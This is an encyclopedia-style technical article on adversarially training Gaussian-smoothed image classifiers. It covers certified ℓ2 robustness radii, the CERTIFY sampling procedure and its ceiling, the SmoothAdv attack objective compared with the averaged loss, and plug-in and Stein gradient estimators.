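# Adversarial training of Gaussian-smoothed classifiers

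## What is a Gaussian-smoothed classifier, and why does its training decide what can be certified?

Adversarial training of Gaussian-smoothed classifiers is a family of methods for building image classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same under small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. It combines two older ideas, randomized smoothing and adversarial training. Randomized smoothing runs a neural network on many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common label. The size of the majority determines a distance within which no change to the image can alter that label. Adversarial training trains a network on images that an attack has already altered. Salman, Yang and colleagues introduced the combination in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). They attacked the smoothed classifier instead of the network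 inside it and trained on the resulting images.

Gaussian smoothing and adversarial training both address the vulnerability of image classifiers to adversarial perturbations. Modern classifiers do well on ordinary test images, but someone who knows the network can usually find an adversarial perturbation, a change δ so small that x + δ looks just like the original image x to a person but gets a different, wrong label from the network. The work on Gaussian smoothing measures the size of δ by its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all pixel values. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a perturbation of norm 1.0 could change one pixel by 255, the full range, or a thousand pixels by 8 each.

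### Empirical and certified defences

Ordinary adversarial training is the most successful of the empirical defences. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a saddle-point problem, which for ℓ2 perturbations reads

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} \ell(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

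The inner maximization looks for the perturbation within an attack radius ε that makes the loss ℓ as large as possible, and the outer minimization adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce that loss. The inner step is usually done with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes T small steps in the direction that raises the loss and, whenever a step leaves the ball of radius ε around x, moves back to the nearest point of the ball. The network is then trained on the attacked image instead of the original. Danskin's theorem justifies this substitution for continuously differentiable functions. Networks with ReLU units are not continuously differentiable, and PGD only approximates the maximum, so the case for the method rests largely on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

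Adversarial training does not prove that a classifier is robust. If PGD finds no adversarial example near an image, a stronger attack still might, and stronger attacks later broke many of the heuristic defences in the literature. A certified defence gives a radius around an input within which no perturbation is guaranteed to change the label, whatever method the attacker uses. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the robust radius, which is the true distance from an input x to the nearest point with another label, from the certified radius, which is a computable lower bound on that distance. Computing the robust radius of a deep network is NP-hard for ℓ1 distance, and Zhai and colleagues think the same very likely holds for ℓ2. Methods that bound a network's behaviour layer by layer do give certified radii, but in 2019 none of them worked on networks large enough for ImageNet,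 the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The smoothed classifier and its certificate

Smoothing gets around the difficulty by certifying a different classifier. Start with a base classifier f, any function from images to labels; in practice f is a neural network. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise η perturbs the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

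The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each input coordinate, and it is the same for every image. Write p_A for the probability of the most frequent label under this noise and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g keeps its label for every perturbation of ℓ2 norm less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.95) ≈ 1.64. Since the runner-up can hold at most 1 − p_A, one may put that value in place of p_B and get the simpler and slightly more cautious form

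$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

At σ = 0.5, an image on which the base classifier gives the top label to 80% of noisy copies has a certified radius of about 0.42. At 95% the radius is about 0.82, and at 99% about 1.16. Going from 95% to 99% adds nearly as much as going from 80% to 95%, because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply as p_A nears 1. The simpler form, which uses only p_A, gives a smaller radius than the full formula when several classes split the remaining votes. With 80% for the top label and 10% for the runner-up, the full formula would give about 0.53 instead of 0.42. Cohen and colleagues used the simpler form throughout because they observed that the remaining votes usually go to a single class.

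### Why the certificate holds

The original proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing. Salman and colleagues give a shorter proof using a Lipschitz bound. For any function h with values between 0 and 1, let ĥ(x) be the average of h(x + η) over the Gaussian noise η. Then Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) is (1/σ)-Lipschitz, meaning that moving x by a distance ‖δ‖ changes it by at most ‖δ‖/σ.

To see why, set σ = 1 and ask how fast ĥ can change as x moves in a unit direction u. Differentiating the Gaussian integral gives the slope as

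$$u\cdot\nabla\hat h(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[h(x+\eta)\,(\eta\cdot u)\big].$$

Suppose that ĥ(x) = p, which fixes the average of h under the noise. The slope of ĥ is largest when h equals 1 on the half-space where η·u is largest and 0 everywhere else. This maximum slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the normal density. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(ĥ) is the slope of ĥ divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so it cannot exceed 1. For general σ, distances are rescaled and the bound becomes 1/σ.

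Let h be the indicator that f returns label A, so that ĥ is the probability of A under noise, and do the same for a rival label B. A perturbation δ can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most ‖δ‖/σ. The label can change only if the two values meet, which requires 2‖δ‖/σ ≥ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B). The certified radius is therefore (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Using Φ⁻¹ allows larger radii than using the raw probabilities. Salman and colleagues also show that the raw probability has a slope of at most √(2/π)/σ, and a certificate built on that bound alone could never exceed about 0.63σ, even with p_A close to 1.

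The argument does not depend on the internal structure of f. Given only p_A and p_B, R is the largest radius that can be certified, because for any perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed label changes. Their construction is again a half-space, and for a two-class linear classifier the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary. For other classifiers it may be much smaller than that distance, so a small certified radius is weak evidence that a classifier is fragile. For example, Cohen and colleagues also construct a base classifier whose smoothed version gives the same label everywhere, so its robust radius is infinite, but whose certified radius at one point is arbitrarily close to zero.

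### How sampling estimates the radius, and where it stops

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so in practice the certificate comes from a sampling procedure that Cohen and colleagues call CERTIFY. It runs the base classifier on n₀ = 100 noisy copies of the image and takes the most frequent label as the candidate for A. It then draws n = 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many receive that label. Reusing the first copies would bias the estimate of p_A upward. CERTIFY uses this count to compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound p̲_A, an exact confidence bound for a proportion, with failure probability α = 0.001. If p̲_A exceeds one half, CERTIFY returns the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p̲_A). Otherwise it abstains.

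The statistical caution costs little in the middle of the range. If 95,000 of the 100,000 copies get the top label, the lower bound is about 0.948, and the radius at σ = 0.5 drops from 0.82 to about 0.81. At the top of the range it sets a ceiling. Suppose that all 100,000 copies get the same label. The best available lower bound on p_A is then α^(1/n), about 0.99993, and the radius is

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)\approx 3.8\,\sigma.$$

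No image can receive a larger radius than this, even if the base classifier never errs on it. More samples raise the ceiling very slowly. By the same formula, a million samples would raise it to about 4.3σ, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million. Even with 100,000 samples, certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card. From that figure, *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

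The guarantee is thus probabilistic, with at most a 0.1% chance for each image that sampling produced too large a radius. It also applies to the ideal classifier g, which returns the label that infinitely many samples would give. A deployed system estimates g from a finite sample, often a small one, and abstains when the vote is close. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change g's label but may be able to make the deployed system abstain by pushing the vote near an even split.

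### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

The standard score for such a classifier is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Abstentions count as failures. At r = 0 this is the accuracy on clean images. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against every possible attack of size up to r, whereas empirical accuracy, the share of images still labeled correctly under one particular attack, is an upper bound.

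Cohen and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, show the trade-off that σ controls and the effect of the ceiling. Certified accuracies are in percent, for a 110-layer residual network. The second column gives the ceiling, 3.81σ.

| σ | Largest possible radius | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
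| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy falls from 25% at radius 0.75 to zero at 1.0. With 100,000 samples, CERTIFY cannot return a radius above 0.95 at this noise level, so certified accuracy at 1.0 is zero for every network, even one that is robust at that radius. Comparisons between training methods at this σ are therefore of little use beyond 0.95. Certifying larger radii requires a higher σ, which lowers accuracy on clean images. At σ = 1.0, the classifier labels fewer than half of them correctly.

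Abstention also lowers these figures. Salman and colleagues measured how often CERTIFY abstains on the models of Cohen and colleagues that score best at each radius. It abstained on 8.0% of CIFAR-10 test images for the model that is best at radius 0.25, and on 29.5% for the one that is best at radius 1.0. On those images, the top label's share of the vote was below one half or too close to it to certify any radius.

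Two classifiers are hard to compare using a table with a column for every radius, so Zhai and colleagues report a single number, the average certified radius (ACR). It is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified images and abstentions counted as zero. If five images have radii of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, one wrong label and one abstention, the ACR is 0.36, while certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 40%. The ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Because Φ⁻¹ is so steep near 1, a few images with almost unanimous votes can raise the ACR considerably, which has since drawn criticism.

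### Why the training of the base classifier decides the outcome

The theorem holds for any base classifier, including one not trained for smoothing. But the certified radius depends on p_A, and a network that labels clean images accurately may do no better than chance on noisy ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so at σ = 0.5 a typical noise vector has a norm of about 28, while certified radii are around 1. In high dimensions, almost none of the Gaussian's mass lies near its centre, so the noisy copies lie in a region of image space with virtually no natural images. A network trained only on clean images has therefore not learned to classify inputs from that region.

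*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports standard certification results at σ = 0.5 for networks trained with and without noise. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy without noise in training was 8.4% at radius 0, below the 10% expected from guessing, and 0.8% at radius 0.5. With noise in training, it was 63.4% and 41.4%. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0 was 0.4% without noise in training and 56.5% with it. These figures are baselines for the paper's own method, which replaces the noisy forward passes with an analytic approximation, but they agree with the usual assumption that standard certification needs a network trained with noise.

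As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues adopted noise augmentation from earlier work by Lecuyer and others. This method adds fresh Gaussian noise to each training image and trains on the result with its usual label. When they held σ at 0.50 for certification and varied the training noise, any mismatch lowered certified accuracy, and too little noise seemed to hurt more than too much.

Their justification for the recipe also exposes its slack. What one would like to maximize, for each training image x with label y, is the log-probability that the base classifier gives the right label under noise, log P(f(x + η) = y). That probability is an average of zeros and ones, which offers gradient descent nothing to follow, so replace the hard label by F, the network's class probabilities, and aim at the logarithm of the average of F(x + η)_y over the noise. The logarithm is concave, and Jensen's inequality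 gives

$$\log \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[F(x+\eta)_y\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\log F(x+\eta)_y\big].$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the ordinary cross-entropy loss on noisy images. Training with noise augmentation therefore raises a lower bound on an approximation to the quantity that determines the radius. The loss has no term for the radius itself, and the training does not target the directions in which a perturbation would reduce the majority fastest.

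Cohen and colleagues suggested that one might do better by training the base classifier to maximize the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy at a chosen radius. Salman and colleagues acted on this idea by training with an attack that lowers the smoothed classifier's probability for the true label. They left the theorem, CERTIFY and the network architectures unchanged, so any gain in certified accuracy had to come from base classifiers that predict the right label more consistently under noise.

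## What should an attack on a smoothed classifier try to maximise?

Against an ordinary network, PGD tries to maximise the loss on the true label y by following the gradient of that loss with respect to the image. PGD cannot use the smoothed classifier's predicted label g(x) as its objective in the same way. The label stays constant until two classes tie for the most votes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

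The vote share, the probability that f returns y under noise, is a smooth function of the image because it averages over Gaussian noise. That makes it look like a better target than the label, but an attacker has to estimate it from a sample. The estimate is an average of zeros and ones, and its gradient is no more useful here than it was in training. Zhai and colleagues make the same distinction for the network's weights, where the vote share is differentiable in theory but its estimate is not.

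Salman and colleagues therefore replaced the vote with an average of probabilities. The last layer of a classification network, the softmax, converts raw class scores (logits) into a vector of probabilities F(x), and f(x) is simply the class with the largest one. Averaging F over the noise gives the soft smoothed classifier G(x) = E[F(x + η)]. SmoothAdv looks for the image x′ within the attack radius ε of x on which G has the highest cross-entropy loss:

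$$\hat x=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\epsilon}\Big(-\log \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[F(x'+\eta)_y\big]\Big).$$

The logarithm does not affect which x′ is optimal, so the attack amounts to finding the nearby image on which G gives the true class the lowest probability. The problem is highly non-convex, and PGD solves it only approximately, with gradients estimated from a finite number of noise samples.

The Lipschitz bound behind the certificate also limits this attack, because it applies to G as well as to the vote share. A perturbation of length ε can lower Φ⁻¹(G(x)_y) by at most ε/σ. If G gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and ε equals σ, no attack can bring that probability below about 0.61, so the loss can rise from 0.11 to 0.49 at most.

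### The loss of the average and the average of the loss

Cohen and colleagues had already attacked a smoothed classifier, using an objective that they took from earlier work by Li and others. It swaps the order of the logarithm and the average:

$$\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[-\log F(x'+\eta)_y\big].$$

We will call this the averaged loss. To test how tight the certified radius was, they attacked an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, using 20 PGD steps of length 0.1 and 1,000 noise samples per step. They conceded that the averaged loss was not really the objective they cared about. To change the label, an attacker must find a perturbation that gives some other class at least as many votes as the true class, and a high averaged loss does not imply that.

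The averaged loss is the noise-augmentation loss evaluated at x′, so by the same use of Jensen's inequality it is at least as large as the SmoothAdv loss, with equality only when F gives y the same probability on every draw of the noise. This bound is useful to a trainer, who wants both losses to be low. But an attacker wants to raise the loss of G, and raising an upper bound on that loss doesn't guarantee that the loss itself rises.

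A two-class example shows how much the two objectives can differ. Suppose PGD has to choose between two points, A and B, in the ball around x. At A, F gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on 90% of the noise draws and 10⁻⁶ on the other 10%. At B, it gives the true class a probability of 0.4 on every draw.

| Point | Votes for the true class | Averaged loss | SmoothAdv loss |
|---|---|---|---|
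| A | 90% | 1.48 | 0.21 |
| B | 0% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

An attacker who maximizes the averaged loss picks A, where the smoothed classifier is still right and even has a certified radius of 1.28σ. One who maximizes the SmoothAdv loss picks B, where every vote is wrong. Nearly all of A's averaged loss comes from the bad tenth of the draws, which contribute 0.1 × 13.8 = 1.38. The value 10⁻⁶ is not special, since anything below about 0.0003 would make A the winner. (The example is idealized in one respect. Gaussian noise can land anywhere in image space, so "every draw" at B has to mean all but a negligible share of them.)

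The gradients show the same thing draw by draw. For two classes, write z for the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other, so that F_y depends only on z. Then

$$\nabla(\text{SmoothAdv loss})=-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[F_y(1-F_y)\,\nabla z\big]}{\mathbb{E}[F_y]},\qquad \nabla(\text{averaged loss})=-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-F_y)\,\nabla z\big].$$

The averaged loss gives the full weight of 1 to a draw that the network already misclassifies with near certainty. At point A, such draws are a tenth of the noise and carry slightly more than half of the total weight, even though moving them further cannot change any votes. In the SmoothAdv loss their weight is about 10⁻⁶, and practically all of the gradient comes from draws that still vote for the true class.

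Salman and colleagues describe maximising the averaged loss as a search for an adversarial example of F that survives Gaussian noise. That description seems generous, since point A fools F on only one noise draw in ten. The paper's NeurIPS reviewers disagreed about how much credit the new objective deserved. One thought it was "simply like correcting a bug from Cohen's work". Another found the attack very close to Expectation over Transformation, an earlier method by Athalye and others, but later accepted that the change was significant and may look obvious only in hindsight.

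The mathematical case for the SmoothAdv objective is clear, but the experimental case is weaker. Salman and colleagues call the distinction between the two objectives crucial in practice, but their evidence is the poor results of Cohen and colleagues' attack, which used a different dataset and settings. They do not compare the two objectives in the same experiment. The objectives are also identical when an attacker estimates the expectation from a single noise draw, because the average of one number is that number. Salman and colleagues trained their ImageNet models with one draw per image, so the choice of objective cannot explain those results.

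### Deriving the soft objective from the vote

Salman and colleagues also reach the same objective by starting from the hard vote. Let L(x) be the vector of logits, and let ν be the function that puts a 1 on the largest entry of a vector and 0 on all the others. The share of votes for y is then exactly

$$\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=y\big)=\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\nu(L(x+\eta))_y\big].$$

The only obstacle to differentiating inside the average is ν, so they replace it with a softmax that has an adjustable inverse temperature β:

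$$\zeta_\beta(z)_y=\frac{e^{\beta z_y}}{\sum_{c}e^{\beta z_c}}.$$

As β grows, ζ_β approaches ν, and the averaged softmax approaches the true vote share. At β = 1, ζ_β(L(x)) is the network's ordinary output F(x), so minimizing the average of ζ₁ over the ball is equivalent to maximizing the SmoothAdv loss. The soft smoothed classifier is one of a family of approximations to the vote, and β = 1 is special only because networks normally train with it.

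Raising β would make the approximation more faithful. If a two-class network gives the true class 0.51, then β = 10 turns this into 0.60 and β = 100 into 0.98, close to the full vote that f casts. But a higher β would also leave only draws very close to the decision boundary contributing much to the gradient, and a sample of a few draws may contain none of these. Each draw has a weight proportional to βs(1 − s), where s is the sharpened probability. For a draw with F_y = 0.9, this weight is 0.09 at β = 1 and about 3 × 10⁻⁹ at β = 10. In the limit, the attacker is back to counting votes and has no gradient.

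Salman and colleagues expected this trade-off. A larger β should make the best possible solution a better attack on g, but it also makes the optimization harder, and they could not say whether PGD would find a better or worse perturbation. They left the experiment to others. Zhai and colleagues kept β as an adjustable parameter in the soft smoothed classifier for their training method, which does not use attacks.

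### How far the soft score can differ from the vote

The gap is widest when the network only just favours the true class on every noisy copy. If a two-class network gives the true class F_y = 0.51 on every copy, the soft score is 0.51 but the vote is unanimous. With 100,000 samples, CERTIFY would return its maximum radius of 3.8σ. Putting the soft score into the radius formula instead would give 0.025σ.

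For two classes, simple bounds connect the two quantities. Every copy that votes for y has F_y above 0.5, and every copy that votes against it has F_y of at most 0.5. Writing v for the vote share of the true class, it follows that

$$2G(x)_y-1\;\le\;v\;<\;2G(x)_y.$$

An attacker who pushes the soft score below 0.25 has certainly made the vote wrong, and a soft score above 0.75 means the vote is still correct. In between, either outcome is possible. If F_y is 0.51 on 60% of the draws and 0 on the rest, the soft score is only 0.31, but the smoothed classifier still gives the right label. If F_y is 1 on 45% of the draws and 0.45 on the rest, the soft score is 0.70, but the label is wrong.

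The attacker's guarantee gets much weaker with more classes, because a class can win a noisy copy's vote with a probability barely above 1/K, where K is the number of classes. To be sure of taking away the true class's majority, an attacker would have to push that class's soft score below 1/(2K), which is 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0005 on ImageNet. Even then, the label changes only if the lost votes concentrate on one rival. Cohen and colleagues observed that they usually do, which is reassuring because the SmoothAdv objective lowers the true class's score without choosing a class to replace it.

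The substitution can waste part of an attack. Lowering F_y from 0.99 to 0.6 on a large share of the noise draws raises the SmoothAdv loss considerably but changes no votes, because y is still the top class.

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, raise a related objection about training. A base classifier only needs to return the same label on every noisy copy to have the largest possible certified radius, so its confidence need not be near 1. Minimizing the cross-entropy of the soft average usually leads to high confidence anyway, and so misses many solutions that would be just as good. Their method instead penalizes disagreement between the predictions on different noisy copies. They compared networks' outputs for 10,000 noise samples of one test image from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the network trained with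 their method was less confident than the others but more consistent. A single image is weak evidence, but it suggests that training can produce networks somewhat like the 0.51 example.

An attack that maximises the wrong objective can waste training effort, but it doesn't make any certified radius wrong, because the certificate still comes from the hard vote.

### Evidence that soft attacks work on the hard classifier

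Salman and colleagues state that adversarial examples for the soft smoothed classifier G are also good adversarial examples for the hard smoothed classifier g. They tested this by running 20 steps of PGD on the SmoothAdv objective against the CIFAR-10 models that Cohen and colleagues had trained with noise augmentation, then measuring how many of the attacked images g still labeled correctly by majority vote. For each attack radius, they reported the highest accuracy among the models with σ from 0.12 to 1.0. They repeated the test with different numbers of noise samples m in the attack's gradient estimate and compared the results with ordinary PGD on the base classifier.

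With m = 1 the attack was weaker than ordinary PGD. Increasing m strengthened it and brought the measured accuracy closer to the certified accuracy, with no noticeable improvement beyond m = 128. The measured accuracy depends on the hard classifier's votes, so the test shows that lowering the soft score reduces the number of correct hard labels. Some of the attack's successes may be abstentions, however, because Salman and colleagues count an image as correct only if the classifier returns the right label, and a near tie can make it abstain.

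A gap remained between the accuracy under attack and the certified accuracy, and one reviewer of Salman and colleagues' paper called it big. This experiment cannot separate two possible sources of the gap. The soft attack may miss perturbations that would change the hard label, or no such perturbations may exist within the attack's radius, because the certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest one.

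A strong attack on the hard vote would help settle this. Salman and colleagues had a candidate, a gradient estimate that uses only the network's outputs, so it also works when those outputs are hard labels. They tested it on the soft objective, where it produced a weak attack. They suspect that the estimates vary too much from one set of noise samples to the next.

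## Why does attacking an average over noise call for Monte Carlo gradient estimates?

At each step, PGD moves the image along the gradient of the attacker's loss. For an ordinary network, one round of backpropagation gives this gradient exactly. The SmoothAdv loss is −log G(x′)_y, and G averages the network's output over all possible noise, so its gradient contains an integral:

$$\nabla_{x'}\big(-\log G(x')_y\big)=-\frac{1}{G(x')_y}\,\nabla_{x'}\int_{\mathbb{R}^d}F(x'+\eta)_y\,\varphi_\sigma(\eta)\,d\eta.$$

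Here φ_σ is the density of the Gaussian noise and d is the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels.

If F is a linear two-class classifier followed by a softmax, F_y depends on the noise only through its component along the weight vector, so the average over the noise reduces to a one-dimensional integral. A deep network depends on the noise in far more complicated ways, and its average has no closed form. Numerical integration on a grid is also infeasible, because even two grid points per dimension would require 2^3072 evaluations of the network.

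Random sampling works much better. Since F_y lies between 0 and 1, its average over m random draws has a standard error of at most 0.5/√m regardless of the dimension, which is about 0.04 for 128 draws. CERTIFY relies on the same fact when it counts votes. But an attacker needs the slope of G in each of the 3,072 pixel directions, and the number of draws this takes depends heavily on how the attacker differentiates the average.

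### The plug-in estimator

Salman and colleagues draw m noise vectors η₁, …, η_m, put the average over these draws in place of the average over all noise, and backpropagate through the result:

$$\nabla_{x'}\big(-\log G(x')_y\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_{x'}\Big(-\log\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}F(x'+\eta_i)_y\Big).$$

The plug-in estimator approximates the gradient using m noisy copies of the input. If F is smooth, the estimate converges to the true gradient as m grows. Each evaluation requires running the network forward and backward on all m copies.

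Write F_i for F(x′ + η_i)_y, the probability that the network gives the true class on the i-th copy. The gradient of F_i equals F_i times the gradient of log F_i, so the estimator becomes

$$-\frac{\sum_i\nabla F_i}{\sum_j F_j}\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,\nabla\big(-\log F_i\big),\qquad w_i=\frac{F_i}{\sum_j F_j}.$$

Each noisy copy contributes the gradient of its own cross-entropy loss, weighted by its share of the total true-class probability. Suppose that four copies have true-class probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.001. Their weights are 0.39, 0.35, 0.26 and 0.0004, so the fourth copy, which the network already misclassifies, has almost no effect on the attack. Averaging the four losses, an approach Salman and colleagues rejected, would give each copy a weight of 0.25. With only a few noise samples, the weights therefore concentrate the attack on copies to which the network still gives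 a high true-class probability, as the SmoothAdv objective does over the whole noise distribution.

Normalized weights of the same form appeared earlier in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov, 2015), where a generative model is trained on the logarithm of an average over k random samples and each update is a weighted mean of per-sample gradients. Computing the weights takes only forward passes, so Burda and colleagues save computation by running all k samples forward, picking one at random with probability equal to its weight, and backpropagating through that one alone. They estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so for large k this reduces the arithmetic by a factor of about three. It also increases the variance of the updates, but in their experiments the saved computation was worth the extra variance. Salman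 and colleagues do not try this, but a SmoothAdv attacker could, and with m = 8 the computation per step would fall from 24 forward-pass equivalents to 10.

### The bias, and why it matters less than it seems to

The plug-in estimator is biased, as Salman and colleagues point out. Averaged over many repetitions with the same m, it does not equal the true gradient. The bias comes from the logarithm. Let μ be the true average G(x′)_y, let s² be the variance of F_y over the noise, and let F̄ be the mean of the m draws. Expanding the logarithm around μ gives

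$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\bar F\big]\;\approx\;-\log\mu+\frac{s^2}{2m\mu^2}.$$

The linear term of the expansion vanishes because F̄ is correct on average, and the quadratic term leaves a positive error of order 1/m. *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022) derives the same formula for a probability in astronomy and notes that the random error shrinks only as 1/√m, so the bias is negligible in comparison when there are many samples. This reasoning does not cover a SmoothAdv attack that uses only one or two draws per step.

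At m = 1 the two objectives are the same, so the expected gradient is exactly that of the averaged loss, whichever formula the code uses. As m increases, the expected loss falls from the averaged loss toward the SmoothAdv loss. Burda and colleagues proved for their own estimator that the expected value moves steadily toward the true value as the number of samples grows, and the proof carries over.

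The two-class example from the comparison of objectives shows how quickly this can happen. The smoothed classifier was still right at point A, where a tenth of the draws were bad, and wrong at point B, so a good attack should prefer B. The expected plug-in loss at each point is:

| Noise samples m | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
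| All noise | 0.21 | 0.92 |

Two draws are enough to reverse the ranking here, because the loss at A is now enormous only when both draws are bad, which happens 1% of the time. The example is extreme, and a real network would not change so abruptly between m = 1 and m = 2, but it suggests that most of the damage from the logarithm occurs at very small m.

An attacker with a fixed number of draws should average them all inside one logarithm. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) analyses estimators that average several logarithms, each of a separate sample mean, and finds that for a fixed total number of samples, the error bound is lowest with a single logarithm over all of them. By that reasoning, one plug-in estimate from 128 draws should be better than the average of 16 estimates from 8 draws each.

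One could also correct the bias directly with the jackknife, which combines the estimate from all m draws with the estimates that leave out one draw at a time. *Importance Weighted Hierarchical Variational Inference* (2019) shows that this reduces the bias from order 1/m to order 1/m². It also increases the variance, according to *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018).

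For SmoothAdv the correction is probably unnecessary, because an attack mainly needs the direction of the gradient. The plug-in gradient is −(1/m)Σ∇F_i divided by F̄. The numerator is an unbiased estimate of −∇G(x′)_y, which points in the same direction as the gradient of the SmoothAdv loss, and F̄ is positive, so dividing by it changes only the length. PGD for ℓ2 perturbations usually rescales the gradient to a fixed length before each step. With that rescaling, the attack takes the same step with or without the logarithm, so the logarithm's bias doesn't affect it.

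Rescaling does not help when m = 1, though. A single noisy copy always has a weight of 1, so it moves the image just as far whether the network has already misclassified that copy or still classifies it correctly.

### A gradient that needs no backpropagation

The plug-in estimator differentiates the network. It is also possible to differentiate the Gaussian instead. Substituting t = x′ + η in the integral moves x′ out of F and into the density:

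$$G(x')_y=\int F(t)_y\,\varphi_\sigma(t-x')\,dt.$$

The derivative of φ_σ(t − x′) with respect to x′ is φ_σ(t − x′)(t − x′)/σ². Changing back to η gives

$$\nabla_{x'}G(x')_y=\mathbb{E}_\eta\Big[\frac{\eta}{\sigma^2}\,F(x'+\eta)_y\Big].$$

This identity is Stein's lemma. To check the sign, suppose that F_y tends to be larger when the noise brightens the top of the image. Noise vectors that brighten the top then get more weight in the average, so the gradient points toward a brighter top, as it should. One formula in the appendix of the paper by Salman and colleagues has the sign reversed, although their main text and proof use the right one. Differentiating F instead, as in the plug-in estimator, gives the same gradient, and *GSmooth* (2022), which extends smoothing to transformations other than additive noise, includes that version as a step in its proof.

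The Stein estimator replaces the expectation with an average over m draws:

$$\nabla_{x'}G(x')_y\;\approx\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\eta_i}{\sigma^2}\,F(x'+\eta_i)_y.$$

In theory, it has several advantages. It is unbiased for every m. It uses only the network's outputs, so it requires no backward pass or stored intermediate activations. With hard labels, it estimates the gradient of the vote share itself, which would remove the mismatch between the soft score and the vote.

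A short calculation supports the suspicion of Salman and colleagues that high variance made their attack with this estimator weak. Each draw contributes the vector ηF/σ². In thousands of dimensions the squared length of η is always very close to dσ², so the squared length of the contribution is about dF²/σ². Averaging m independent contributions gives

$$\text{squared error}\;\approx\;\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[F^2]}{m\,\sigma^2}.$$

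The exact expression subtracts a tiny term, the squared length of the true gradient divided by m. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, m = 128 and F near 0.5, the squared error is about 24.

The true gradient is much shorter than that. The bound behind the certificate limits the slope of G to φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where p is the value of G and φ is the standard normal density. This limit is largest at p = 0.5, where it is about 0.80 for σ = 0.5, so the squared length of the gradient is at most 0.64. The squared error is at least 37 times as large. A slope of 0.80 also requires F to jump from 0 to 1 across a flat boundary through x′, in which case E[F²] is 0.5 and the squared error is 48, about 75 times the squared length of the gradient.

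### What a baseline can and cannot repair

Much of this error has an obvious source. If F is about 0.5 on every copy, the estimator is mostly an average of 0.5η_i/σ², which carries no information about the image. Its expected value is zero, but it is far from zero for any particular set of draws. The standard remedy is to subtract a constant b, called a baseline:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\eta_i}{\sigma^2}\,\big(F(x'+\eta_i)_y-b\big).$$

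Since the noise has mean zero, the estimator is unbiased for any baseline b that does not depend on the draws. The best b is close to the average of F, and it replaces E[F²] in the error formula with the variance of F. If F has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the squared error at m = 128 is about 25 without a baseline and about 1 with one.

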